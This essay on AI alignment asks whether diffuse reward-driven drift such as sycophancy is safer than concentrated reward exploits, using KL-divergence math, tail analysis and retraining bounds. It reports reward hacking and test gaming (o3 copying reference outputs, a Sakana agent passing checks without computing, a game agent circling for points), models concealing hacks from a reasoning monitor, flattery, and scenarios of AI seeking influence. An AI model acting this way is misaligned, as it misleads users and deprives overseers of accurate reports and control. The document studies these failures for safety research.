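# Is diffuse optimization drift safer than concentrated reward exploits?

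## How optimizing a flawed reward leads to a broad drift or a narrow exploit

Developers shape the behaviour of most modern AI systems by scoring their outputs and adjusting the systems to raise the score. The score stands in for something harder to measure, such as whether an answer helped the user, and never matches it exactly, so a system can raise its score in ways nobody intended. It may change nearly all its outputs slightly, as when a chatbot grows a little more flattering in every conversation. Or it may keep nearly all its outputs the same but find a few that score very highly for a bad reason, as when a coding agent rewrites a program's tests instead of fixing the program. Both failures cause problems for the overseer, meaning whoever or whatever checks the system's outputs and can change its training or withdraw it. Which failure causes more problems is less clear, and depends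 a good deal on how training produces each.

### Training on a reward

Developers first train a language model on a very large body of writing to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). At that point, the model will continue a passage but will not reliably answer a question. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on the training that follows, gives the example of a model that follows a question about the capital of France with one about the capital of Germany.

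Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method that became standard around the release of ChatGPT, fixes this in three steps. Developers first train the language model to imitate roughly 10,000 example answers. Then they show people pairs of answers to the same prompt, ask which is better, and train a second model, the reward model, on the choices. The reward model gives each answer a score, and a bigger gap between two scores means a higher predicted probability that people will pick the higher-scoring answer. In the last step, the language model writes answers to a large set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more probable. Newer systems add training on tasks that a program can check, such as solving math problems or writing code that passes tests.

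In both kinds of training the algorithm works from the score alone, and the score is a proxy. The people who compare answers for pay are not the people who will use the chatbot, and the reward model only approximates their choices. A test suite covers the cases that somebody thought to write down. A simple way to keep track of the gap is to split the score of any output into two parts:

U = V + X

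U is the proxy reward, the score that training raises. V is the true value, or how good the output is by the standard the score is meant to measure. The reward error, X, is U minus V. It is positive for a flattering but mistaken answer that labellers like, and negative for a correct answer that they find curt. Developers can see U for every output, but they learn V only by careful checking, if at all.

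### Goodhart's law

Proxies caused trouble long before language models. The British economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. The best-known wording comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who wrote in 1997 about audits of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

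In RLHF, Goodhart's law usually appears as a growing gap between proxy reward and quality. The proxy reward keeps rising throughout training, while quality, measured by a separate evaluation, rises, peaks and then declines. Lambert distinguishes this from overfitting, where a model memorizes its training examples and does badly on new ones. Here the model gets better at earning the reward even on new prompts, but the reward is a flawed measure of quality.

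Goodhart's law doesn't predict how the damage is distributed across answers. Average quality could fall because every answer gets slightly worse or because one answer in a hundred becomes worthless, and these are very different situations for an overseer.

### The cost of moving away from the original model

Developers seldom let training chase the score without limit. The model they start from writes fluent and mostly sensible text, and a model that strays far from it may end up repeating odd tokens that the reward model happens to score well. So they subtract a penalty from the reward for distance from the original model, and the usual measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

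KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) log [P(y) / Q(y)]

Q(y) is the probability that the original model produces output y, P(y) is the probability that the trained model produces it, and the sum runs over all outputs. The divergence is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. It is zero when the two models are identical. At 0.5 nats, outputs sampled from the trained model are, on geometric average, about 1.65 times as probable under that model as under the original.

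The formula can give a small value even for a drastic exploit if the exploit is narrow. It averages over the new model's outputs, so a change confined to 1% of them gets a weight of 1%. Because of the logarithm, making an output ten thousand times more probable contributes only about 9.2 nats multiplied by that output's new share.

According to Lambert, most RLHF implementations in 2026 still use a KL penalty, though many developers of reasoning models, which train at length on checkable problems, have dropped it. KL divergence is still a sensible measure of drift in those models. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) found that even without a penalty, reinforcement learning tends towards the solution to a new task that is closest in KL to the original model.

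*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) starts from the distribution with the highest average reward for a fixed KL budget. It is obtained by multiplying each output's original probability by exp(λU), where U is the output's reward, and rescaling so that the probabilities add up to one. The parameter λ measures how hard training pushes. At λ = 0.7, if one answer scores a point higher than another, its probability relative to the other about doubles. Real training algorithms only approximate this distribution, but the approximation is good enough to show where drifts and exploits come from.

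### Diffuse drift and concentrated exploits

A diffuse drift is a small change across a large share of outputs toward whatever the reward mistakenly favors. The standard example is sycophancy, which means agreeing with or praising a user more than the facts warrant. OpenAI acknowledged in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that an April 2025 update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT noticeably more eager to please.

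Under the reweighting rule, this can happen without anyone asking for it. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) proved that under weak optimization, the frequency of any trait changes by approximately λ times the covariance between the trait and the reward, measured over the original model's answers. If agreeable answers tend to score slightly higher, training makes agreement slightly more common.

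They then checked whether agreeable answers score higher. They took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one, generated 64 replies that went along with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, and scored them all with public reward models. The agreeing replies had the higher average on roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts. When they had a model write several replies and kept the top-scoring one, sycophancy rose with the number of replies on those prompts and fell on the others. Because they had instructed the model to agree or to correct, the 30 to 40% reflects how the reward models score replies, not how often any chatbot flatters people.

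In their result, the shift in a trait that an answer either has or lacks is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the trait's original frequency. With the same gap in reward, a trait present in half of all answers shifts about 25 times as far as one present in 1% of them. Mild pressure therefore causes drift mostly in things the model already does often, while a rare output, such as an unusual exploit, needs a far larger reward before training has much effect on it.

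A concentrated exploit is a rare or narrow kind of output that earns a very high proxy reward through reward error. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the best-known example, an agent trained on the boat-racing game CoastRunners, which awards points for hitting targets along the route and not for progress around the course. The researchers had assumed that the score would track the aim of finishing the race. The agent instead found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each pass to their reappearance. Its boat caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way, but the agent scored on average 20% more than human players without finishing the course.

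The exploit is narrow because circling in a lagoon is a tiny fraction of the possible ways to steer a boat. Training can still make a narrow exploit common, and circling became this agent's whole strategy.

A reward can look sound on typical outputs and still contain a narrow exploit. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a toy example with three possible outputs. Two are common, at 49% each, with true acceptabilities of 0.9 and 0.6. The third occurs 2% of the time and has an acceptability of 0.4, but a spurious feature earns it the highest reward. Across the original model's outputs, the reward still correlates positively with acceptability, so a developer who compared the two on a typical sample would find nothing alarming. Strong optimization nonetheless moves probability onto the third output, which is the least acceptable.

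People often call both failures "reward hacking". *Confusion around the term reward hacking* classifies both the boat and the sycophantic chatbot as exploiting a badly specified reward. It distinguishes them from a model that cheats on its current task, for instance by overwriting tests, because a model may pick up that habit even if nothing in its training rewarded cheating. The calculation below applies only when a flawed reward causes the behavior.

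### A worked example

Suppose that V and X are independent among the original model's outputs, and that each follows a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1). Because U = V + X, the weight exp(λU) is the product of exp(λV) and exp(λX), and each factor reweights one variable's distribution. Multiplying a standard normal density by exp(λv) and rescaling shifts the curve right by λ without changing its shape. The means of V and X therefore both rise by λ. Each shift adds λ²/2 nats of KL divergence from the original distribution, for a total of λ² nats.

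With a budget of 0.5 nats, λ is 0.71. Average true value and average reward error each rise by 0.71, and the proxy reward rises by 1.41. The change is small and spread across every kind of output. If X is flattery, the typical answer is now about as flattering as an answer at the 76th percentile was before. That shift is noticeable in aggregate, though it would be unremarkable in any one conversation.

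Half of the gain in score here is a real gain in V, so the drift has done no harm by that measure. This result depends on assuming that V and the reward error X are independent. By the covariance rule, true value changes by λ(Var(V) + Cov(V, X)), which is negative if high reward error coincides strongly enough with low value, as it can when a model is rewarded for agreeing with a user who has the facts wrong. A commenter on the 2023 essay *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, which uses the same U = V + X model, argued that independent noise is a poor model of proxy error because a proxy typically works well in the familiar situations that led people to choose it and fails in unfamiliar ones.

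Now suppose instead that the original model has one peculiar output with a probability of one in a million, a true value of 0 (no better or worse than average) and a reward error of 1,000. Let training raise its probability to 1% and scale everything else down in proportion. The cost is

0.01 × ln(0.01 / 0.000001) + 0.99 × ln(0.99 / 0.999999) ≈ 0.092 − 0.010 = 0.082 nats.

The exploit raises the mean proxy reward by about 10, seven times as much as the drift did, using less than a sixth of the earlier budget. True value does not increase, and the other 99% of outputs follow the same distribution as before.

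The same reweighting rule produces both the broad drift and the narrow exploit. The exploit reaches 1% of outputs when λ is only about 0.009, which shifts the bell curves of ordinary outputs by less than a hundredth of a standard deviation. Doubling λ to 0.018 raises the exploit's share to 99%, unless a limit stops the optimization first. A firm limit of 0.5 nats would stop it at about 5%.

### Why the tails decide

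The two calculations differ in how quickly extreme reward errors become rare. A quantity is light-tailed if the chance of exceeding a level x shrinks at least exponentially as x grows, and heavy-tailed if it shrinks more slowly. Human height is light-tailed and wealth is heavy-tailed. If two strangers have a combined height of four metres, most likely both are tall, but if they have a combined fortune of a hundred million dollars, most likely one of them has nearly all of it. In a talk on rare events, Rhee (2019) describes this as the difference between disasters in which everything goes wrong and disasters caused by a few catastrophes.

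A high proxy reward U can come from true value V, error X, or both. If V and X are normally distributed, each further step up in either is disproportionately improbable. Of the outcomes at least four standard deviations above the mean, fewer than one in a hundred reach five. The most likely way to get a high U is therefore to combine a moderate amount of V with a moderate amount of X, and training spreads its effect over many outputs. If X has a heavy tail and V does not, an error twice as large as an already large one is only a little less probable, so the most likely way to get a high U is through a few huge errors.

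Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, note that raising a very rare output from its original probability q to a small share α adds approximately α log(α/q) to the KL divergence. The gain in reward is α times the output's score. Ignoring the small log α term, the reward gained per nat is therefore about x / log(1/q) for an output with error x. If errors follow a normal distribution, log(1/q) grows like x²/2, so the reward per nat falls as x increases. An error of 1,000 would have a log-probability near −500,000, and raising it to a 1% share would require about 5,000 nats instead of 0.082. With a heavy tail, log(1/q) grows more slowly than x, so the reward per nat keeps rising as outputs become more extreme, which Kwa and colleagues formalize in theorems.

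The effect of optimization also depends on the tail of the true goal, V. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) summarizes results in which optimization stays useful when V has a heavier tail than the error, but becomes useless and then harmful as the error's tail grows heavier than V's.

The evidence so far suggests that actual reward models have light tails, at least for chat. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models. One, Starling 7B-alpha, gave text from a chat model scores that looked approximately normal. They also searched for the highest-scoring token sequences, and the best one they found was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would require 13.35 nats of KL divergence, for a gain in average reward of less than 0.03. Zhang and colleagues likewise describe common open reward models as roughly light-tailed on ordinary prompts. This kind of search can miss better sequences,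 and light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors without proving them.

That reassurance does not extend to coding agents. A pass-or-fail score has a ceiling and so no heavy tail, but the reweighting rule multiplies the probability of every passing output by the same factor, whether it passed honestly or not. If the original model solves a hard problem once in a billion attempts and produces an output that fools the tests once in a thousand, cheats will still outnumber solutions by a million to one after training. Exploits can therefore dominate whenever the original model produces them more often than honest solutions.

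### What "safer" could mean

People who call one of these failures safer than the other may mean, among other things, that it is easier to notice. An overseer who sees the boat in its lagoon will almost certainly realize that something is wrong, but first has to come across it. An overseer of a flattering chatbot encounters the problem throughout its answers, but may never find one bad enough to report.

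They may mean that it is easier to correct. This depends on whether developers can trace the fault to its source in the reward, and whether the fix removes the behaviour or only the version they caught.

"Safer" might also mean less harmful before correction, which depends as much on the number of bad outputs as on how bad each one is. Without estimates of both, it is hard to compare a small error in a billion conversations with a large one in a few thousand.

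"Safer" might also mean less likely to cause irreversible harm. Developers can withdraw a model in an afternoon, but they cannot recover data that an agent deleted or undo a decision that someone made with a chatbot's encouragement. A failure can do this kind of damage the first time it happens, even if every overseer would spot it at once.

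## The case that exploits are safer because they can be seen and patched

The view that concentrated exploits are the safer failure starts from cases like the boat circling in its lagoon. In such cases, a single output is enough to prove, without statistics, that something is wrong with the reward. That output also gives the overseer most of what they need to remove the exploit.

When an output gets an absurdly high score, some part of the scoring must be responsible, so a developer can check each part until they find it. For the boat, it is the points for targets that reappear. The developer can then reward progress around the course instead, train again and check whether the boat finishes the race. They can keep this check as a regression test, which is a test that programmers rerun after every later change. If the circling comes back, the test fails and somebody finds out the same day.

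Flattery in a chatbot is much harder to identify and fix than a reward exploit. Warm praise for a mediocre poem might be tact, and reasonable people could disagree about any one answer. The fault shows only in the average over many answers, and it comes from thousands of choices by labellers, each of which may look fine on its own. Developers have no single line to delete, and to write a regression test they would need to agree on how much praise is too much.

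Drift can also change the standard people use to judge the next version. Suppose each release of a chatbot is a tenth of a standard deviation more flattering than the last, and developers compare each release only with its predecessor. A careful judge shown one answer from each would find the newer one more flattering about 53% of the time, barely more than chance. After ten releases, the gap from the original is a full standard deviation, and the same judge would pick the newer answer 76% of the time, but the developers don't make that comparison. Users may also have come to expect the praise, and if their ratings help train the next reward model, the drift reinforces itself. Exploits are less likely to have this effect, because a programmer who has seen a hundred deleted tests still knows that deleting tests doesn't fix the program.

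### Feedback loops for researchers

*Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* (2025) argues that research on reward hacking should have better feedback loops than many other areas of AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people want. As models hack their rewards more often, researchers get real cases to test their ideas on and can find out fairly quickly whether a fix worked.

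In one of the essay's examples, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that OpenAI's o3 attempted reward hacking in between 1% and 2% of all its task attempts. In one task, o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics chip, and a script checked the program's answers against those of a reference program before scoring its speed. o3 wrote code that copied the reference program's answers, and a comment in the code called this a "cheating route". A researcher studying this behaviour can compare it with a correct answer, see from the score what the model gained, and read a comment that comes close to admitting the cheating.

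Companies have their own reasons to fix reward hacking. The essay notes that it makes models less useful to customers and hinders further reinforcement learning. The essay lists these incentives as a reason for outside researchers to work on something else, but they also support the view that exploits get corrected.

The essay does not compare exploits with drift, though. Its definition of reward hacking is broad enough to include a flattering chatbot, and it warns of AI advisors that tell people what they want to hear. Most of its examples come from programming, where results are easy to check, and it asks whether anyone has good demonstrations from other fields. Exploits may therefore seem easier to detect than drift partly because people have looked for them in code.

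Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* gives some reason to think that a person can notice a general tendency without a spectacular example. It describes models that do sloppy work, oversell it and make up nonsensical excuses for stopping early. The author suspects that these faults are more common or more visible on tasks that are hard to check. This is one heavy user's impression, mostly of two Anthropic models, and it gives no rates.

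### Drift on the scale of a society

Drift across an economy could be even harder to identify than drift in one chatbot. The best-known version of this worry is the first of two scenarios in Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019). Christiano, an alignment researcher, distinguishes goals that are easy to measure from those that are hard to measure. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many kinds of persuasion and keep whatever works. Trial and error is little use for helping Bob figure out whether he *should* vote for Alice, because the helper can't quickly measure whether they succeeded.

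Machine learning widens this gap, since it can search through enormous numbers of strategies for improving whatever people can measure. Companies get better at making profits, and police forces at lowering the number of complaints. At first these measures roughly track what people want. Later they stop doing so, and the police do best by suppressing complaints. Christiano expects people to cope "for a while" by noticing the problems, improving the measures and adding restrictions. Eventually the repairs become too complicated for human reasoning and depend on trial and error aimed at something else that is easy to measure. There may never be a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong, partly because people really will be getting richer.

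The scenario requires that optimization of simple measures outpace human reasoning about what people want, that repairs to the measures fall behind, and that people be unable to opt out. Christiano defends the last condition by predicting that states that "put on the brakes" will fall behind economically and militarily. If repairs keep pace, the world stays in the manageable early phase.

The scenario supports the claim that a gradual failure can escape correction. The gradual failure is society's loss of control over where it is going, not small shifts in a model's outputs. By the end, companies are making their money through manipulation, extortion and theft, and any one of those acts would be flagrant.

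Christiano described something closer to the moving standard in a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan, host of the podcast AXRP. He said that if a society goes down a bad path in working out what it values, its members are "by construction now happy" with where they have ended up, and there is nobody outside the society to call for another try. He was talking about humanity's long-run deliberation about its values, so applying the point to successive versions of a chatbot is an inference, though a natural one.

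*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a different mechanism. Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, states and cultures serve people tolerably well in large part because they need people. About 60% of US GDP has gone to labour for over a century, and governments depend on citizens for taxes, soldiers and officials. If AI takes over this work, people lose that leverage. The paper compares the result to states that live on oil revenue and can give their citizens less attention. Voting and consumer choice would remain, but Kulveit and colleagues expect them to weaken too, because companies that profit from replacing people can use their wealth to influence politics and culture. In their account, humanity ends up unable to command resources or influence outcomes.

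Kulveit and colleagues' conclusion depends on AI replacing human work across nearly all of society, whereas earlier machines replaced particular tasks. It also depends on those who hold back losing out to competitors, and on the failures reinforcing each other. It doesn't depend on any AI system having a flawed reward, and they say explicitly that the drift can happen while each system successfully pursues the goal it was given. In the equation U = V + X, the reward error X could be zero for every system, as judged by the people using it, and humanity could still lose its influence, so a better reward model would not help with that.

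*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) draws a distinction that at first looks like the one between exploits and drift. A *decisive* risk is an abrupt, large-scale event that wipes out humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. An *accumulative* risk builds up through smaller disruptions that weaken society until some trigger causes a collapse it can't recover from. This second path requires disruptions in different areas to amplify each other, and society to become less able to correct itself as they accumulate.

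Kasirzadeh's distinction between decisive and accumulative paths resembles the one between exploits and drift less than it first appears. Her decisive path involves a superintelligence that can reach every major system in the world, which has little in common with a game-playing agent that finds a reward exploit by steering its boat into a lagoon. Her accumulative path consists largely of events that people would notice. In her 2040 scenario, criminals break into household devices, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and a cyberattack on power grids across three continents triggers the final collapse. A series of concentrated exploits could contribute to this kind of collapse as easily as diffuse drift could.

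*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) likewise classes gradual loss of control as a problem of many agents, none of which causes a single defining event. Much of the work of managing it would then fall to whoever handles AI's integration into society, rather than to the developer of any one model.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the scenarios described by Kasirzadeh and by Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes matters worse. People in these scenarios watch their society decline without organizing against it, although disruptive technologies have repeatedly met organized resistance, from the Luddites' attacks on textile machinery in 1811–12 to the Hollywood writers who demanded rules on AI in 2023. This matters for whether drift gets corrected, because people can revolt without a precise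 measurement of the drift, as long as they believe that something is wrong.

Christiano partly agrees. *What failure looks like* predicts a widespread "vague sense that something has gone wrong" and populist pushes for reform, but Christiano expects those pushes to be badly aimed. Kulveit and colleagues add that a state with advanced AI might be able to shut down unrest before it builds up. The historical record doesn't settle whether such pushes would achieve anything, and Jedlička concedes that the direct impact of the machine-breakers was often short-lived.

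These works make it plausible that a gradual change could go uncorrected for a long time, but none of them argues that a concentrated exploit would be safer.

### Do exploits surface in time?

The case for exploits depends on somebody finding them before they do serious damage. The essay on reward hacking describes one that the company Sakana AI missed. Sakana had built an agent to speed up programs for graphics chips, and a script checked each new program by running the original first and comparing the results. In one case the original left its answer in the computer's memory, and the agent's version passed by doing no computation and leaving that answer in place. Independent researchers found the problem after Sakana had released both the agent and its programs.

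The damage in that case was small, but people discovered the exploit only after the release, and the next one might delete something. A commenter who urged researchers to work on the problem said the models of 2025 differed in two main ways from the more frightening systems that might follow. People could still spot most hacks in code with enough effort, and the models would probably admit to them if pressed. The first difference shrinks as models improve relative to the people who check them.

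The second scenario in *What failure looks like* is a harder case for this argument. In it, AI systems seek influence and behave well for as long as good behaviour is the best way to get it. They stop when society has become too dependent on them to recover from their failure. Christiano adds that people who do well at "nipping small failures in the bud" may never get a medium-sized warning. If so, a good record of patching could make overseers overconfident.

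### Does a patch remove the incentive?

A developer can repair the scoring or discourage the behaviour, but only repairing the scoring removes the reason for the exploit. If the developer penalizes the boat for circling in one lagoon, reappearing targets still earn points, and the boat could collect them by circling in another lagoon if there is one.

The earlier worked example, in which a one-in-a-million output has a reward error of 1,000, shows how little a narrow patch might achieve. Suppose a second output is equally rare and has a reward error of 900. The first reaches 1% of outputs when λ, the strength of optimization, is about 0.0092. If the developer blocks it, the second reaches 1% when λ is about 0.0102, so optimization only has to be a ninth stronger to produce the next exploit.

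Patching can also select for exploits that are hard to see. Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal (2025), in *Will AI systems drift into misalignment?*, imagine developers who keep correcting their AI agents until their detectors stop firing. Agents with detectable faults get corrected, while agents with undetectable faults stay as they are and become more common. ("Drift" in their title means a change in a system's goals over many modifications, whatever its outputs look like.)

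In a simulation of 10,000 agents, any agent could turn bad at random, and developers removed a bad agent only if its fault was detectable. The share of good agents fell slowly, roughly with the logarithm of the number of rounds, because removing the agents that quickly went bad left a more stable population. The decline was faster when fewer agents were stable at the start.

Clymer and colleagues think their hypothesis is probably false for the language-model agents of 2025. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, for example, had no training in honesty or harmlessness, yet its written reasoning looked mostly benign. But their point about selection doesn't depend on the whole hypothesis, because any process that removes only the exploits it detects will leave the others.

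*Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* proposes an experiment to test this. Researchers would grade a model's work with a weaker and a stronger model, and train against the hacks both graders catch. They would then check whether hacks that only the stronger grader can catch also become rarer, or whether the model learns to hack more subtly. The essay cites one discouraging result from OpenAI, where training a model against a monitor of its written reasoning mostly stopped it from mentioning its hacks but only slightly reduced how often it hacked.

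### Can people measure drift?

Developers can avoid the problem of the moving standard by keeping a fixed one. In the example of the ten releases, a developer who had kept the first version's answers could compare them with the latest ones, and even a modest sample would show the change because it is present throughout the outputs. Drift also doesn't always have many causes that need separate repairs. In the reward model tests described above, Shapira and colleagues traced one source of sycophancy to a gap in average score between agreeing and correcting replies, and a developer can try to close a gap like that.

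Drift is harder to measure in whole societies, but the people who worry most about it there also propose ways to measure it. Kulveit and colleagues say there are few external reference points for judging whether an economy or culture still serves people, but they suggest tracking AI's share of GDP, the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI, and how much widely consumed content humans still create. Kasirzadeh wants a network of bodies to monitor separate sectors and share what they find, much as financial regulators watch for risks to the whole banking system.

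All of these measurements require someone to think of the trait first. A developer who suspects flattery can track it across releases, but a change nobody has thought to look for could go on for years. Someone also has to decide how much change is too much, a question that hardly comes up with a deleted test. Kasirzadeh leaves setting critical thresholds to later work, and a developer who finds that a chatbot has become 5% more agreeable faces the same difficulty on a smaller scale.

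## The case that drift is safer because no single output does much harm

If slightly too much flattery does little damage, exactly where developers draw the line matters less. People who consider drift the safer failure can concede that it is hard to notice but argue that overseers have time to notice it, because nothing irreversible happens in the meantime. One theoretical result supports them by limiting the total harm from small mistakes in a system that developers keep retraining. Another shows that optimizing an imperfect reward can keep improving the outputs if the reward errors have light tails.

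### Low-stakes decisions

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano made the argument about retraining in 2021. He called a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of an AI system's decisions, and care only about its average behaviour over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain it. This probably describes a chatbot that suggests recipes, but it doesn't describe an agent that can delete a hospital's records.

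Christiano made this precise with three quantities. ρ is the most that any one decision can cost, supposing that the system behaves well from then on. k is the delay before retraining, counted in decisions. T is the total number of decisions. The goal is for the system's total loss, compared with a system that does what its overseers want, to stay within order

ρk√T

which means within some fixed multiple of that amount. Take the multiple to be 1 and k to be 100. After a million decisions the total loss is at most 100,000ρ, or 0.1ρ per decision. After a hundred million it is at most 1,000,000ρ, or 0.01ρ per decision, so a hundred times as many decisions cost only ten times as much. The limit means nothing early on. For the first 10,000 decisions it is at least ρT, which is what the system would lose by making the worst choice every time.

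The square root comes from the theory of online learning, which covers systems that keep learning while in use. After each decision, training adjusts the system by a step of size η. If the steps are too small, the system is slow to correct bad behavior, which adds a loss roughly proportional to 1/η. If they are too large, each example changes the system too much, which adds a loss roughly proportional to ηT. The total is smallest when η is about 1/√T, and both losses are then about √T.

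Mathematicians have proved this for convex problems, in which going downhill on the quantity that training minimizes always leads to its lowest point. Neural networks have no such guarantee. Christiano answers informally that if training has trouble finding a good network, that trouble also holds back the well-behaved system in the comparison.

The argument is attractive because it doesn't require anyone to foresee every situation. When the inputs change, the system performs badly for a while, developers train it on the new cases, and it recovers. If one slightly flattering answer does almost no harm, developers can repeat this cycle many times before the harm adds up to much.

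### Retraining on the wrong objective

This argument depends on the retraining objective being right. Christiano set up the low-stakes problem to work on finding a good objective separately from other difficulties, so he never offered low stakes as protection against a bad one. But drift, in the sense used here, comes from a bad objective. If labellers prefer flattery, retraining on their latest choices will bring the flattery back.

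Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, added a term for this. Their safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe for a particular use, concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. Developers train it through debates in which two AI systems argue over an answer and a human judge picks the winner. If a fraction ε′ of the outputs is still wrong when training has succeeded, the limit on total loss becomes

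ρk√T + ρε′T

The new term grows in direct proportion to the number of decisions. With k = 100 and an error rate of 1%, it adds 0.01ρ per decision until somebody changes the objective. The original term adds 0.1ρ per decision at a million decisions. The two terms are equal at a hundred million decisions, and at ten billion the original term adds only 0.001ρ per decision.

A result in *Adapting to Misspecification in Contextual Bandits* (2021) suggests that cleverer training won't remove the extra term. In each of T rounds, a learner picks an action and sees only that action's reward. If the reward is exactly a linear function of d features, the smallest achievable loss grows like d√T. If the linear model is wrong by up to ε, the loss must grow at least as fast as d√T + ε√d·T, whatever algorithm the learner uses. This learner at least sees the true reward of each action it takes, which a chatbot's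 overseer usually doesn't.

Some errors in judging are harmless. Buhl and colleagues expect random mistakes by human judges to average out during training, leaving systematic ones such as a weakness for emotional appeals. A liking for praise that most labellers share will therefore persist, unlike one labeller's mistake about one poem.

Retraining may not fully close the gap between proxy and true reward, even when the objective is right. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) used a large reward model as the true standard and trained much smaller reward models, the proxies, to match its preferences between pairs of answers. In each of four rounds, they used the large model to compare the latest answers, trained a new proxy, and optimized a language model against it. The gap narrowed, especially when they pooled the comparisons from all rounds.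 A small gap remained after four rounds in every setting they tried, and for most methods the gains tailed off after the third.

They also found that a language model carried over from one round to the next often failed to recover from early overoptimization. Restarting each round from the original model was more reliable but left less room for improvement. The failure to recover is a problem for the low-stakes argument, because a system that learns continuously in use always starts from its current state. The language model had only 410 million parameters, however, so the size of the remaining gap is weak evidence about commercial systems.

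Christiano himself warned that a world of low-stakes decisions could be dangerous. He imagined a society with so many safeguards that any big change would take thousands of days of small steps. If people couldn't understand what the AI systems were doing, the situation could still deteriorate in "a thousand tiny pieces".

The safety case has the same gap. Buhl and colleagues have debaters check whether the agent's research papers contain false claims, but they concede that this might miss errors that are harmful only in combination. As a partial remedy, they reset the agent's isolated datacentre after each run, perhaps every twelve hours, to make it harder for the agent to coordinate a long series of actions. Resets do little against drift, because a habit learned in training needs no coordination and remains after a reset.

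Even an error rate of zero might not be enough. *Unexploitable search* points out that a reward for honesty is compatible with many different answers, and that a misaligned system could exploit this freedom over time. An AI research adviser could say only true things and still steer a laboratory towards one kind of project by choosing which ones to mention, and a judge who checked each statement separately would approve them all.

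### Tails and true value

The other argument for drift concerns how much true value developers gain from optimizing a flawed reward. Optimization tends to produce a broad shift when errors have light tails and a few extreme exploits when they have heavy tails. Kwa and colleagues proved theorems about what happens to true value in each case. As before, the proxy reward U is the sum of the true value V and the error X.

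Suppose first that U has a heavy tail among the original model's outputs. Then for any reward, however high, and any KL budget, however small, some trained model achieves that average reward within that budget. To construct one, pick a high threshold t and raise the probability of scoring above it to c/t. The average reward rises by roughly c or more, because a share c/t of the outputs now scores at least t. If p(t) is the original probability of scoring above t, the cost in KL divergence is at most

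(c/t) × log(1/p(t))

With a heavy tail, log(1/p(t)) grows more slowly than t, so the cost shrinks towards zero as the threshold rises.

For example, let p(t) be 1/t³ and c be 10. With a threshold of 1,000, the exploit appears in 1% of outputs and adds at most 0.21 nats of KL divergence. With a threshold of a million, it appears in one output in 100,000 and adds less than 0.0005 nats, for at least as large a gain in average reward. The exploits that add the least divergence are therefore also the rarest, so an overseer who checks outputs at random is least likely to catch them. If the tail were exponential instead, with p(t) = e^(−t), the divergence would stay near 10 nats however high the threshold.

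If true value V has a light tail, a small KL divergence can move its average only slightly. As the divergence shrinks, that average returns to its level before training, even though the reward may be enormous. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart", but the outcome is milder than the name suggests, since by this measure the model is neither better nor worse than it was before training.

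The theorem proves that such models exist, but training may not find them. With an ordinary KL penalty, Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that reward and divergence will both become large, in which case true value could rise. They worry more about a fixed cap on divergence. Suppose a system under such a cap can vary the quality of its ordinary answers, how often it exploits the reward, and how extreme the exploits are. It gains the most reward by making the exploits more extreme and offsetting the added divergence by letting ordinary quality slip back towards its original level.

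If X has a light tail and is independent of V, and V has no upper limit, then average true value rises without limit as developers relax the KL penalty. As in the earlier bell-curve example, independence means that training reweights V and X separately, so average V rises exactly as it would if developers had optimized true value directly with the same optimization strength λ. This reasoning fails when X has a heavy tail, because the weights exp(λX) then have an infinite average and the reweighted distribution doesn't exist.

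The theorems give the same contrast when optimization means discarding every output that scores below a threshold. If the error has the 1/x³ tail and the threshold is 1,000, an output with a V of 2 is only about 0.6% more likely to pass than one with a V of 0, so the selection hardly favours quality. If the error is standard normal and the threshold is 10, the better output is about 80 million times as likely to pass.

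If these are the alternatives, drift is clearly preferable, since it comes with real improvement. Developers also have some influence over which one they get. Zhang and colleagues propose replacing the KL penalty with one that uses Rényi divergence, which averages a power of the ratio between new and old probabilities where KL divergence averages the logarithm. The version of order 2 is

D₂(P‖Q) = log Σ P(y)² / Q(y)

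The Rényi penalty rises far more than the KL penalty when a rare output becomes common. Raising an output's probability from one in a million to 1% produces a KL divergence of 0.08 nats but a Rényi divergence of 4.6 nats. The bell-curve drift with a KL divergence of 0.5 nats has a Rényi divergence of 1 nat. The exploit therefore has a smaller KL penalty than the drift but a larger Rényi penalty.

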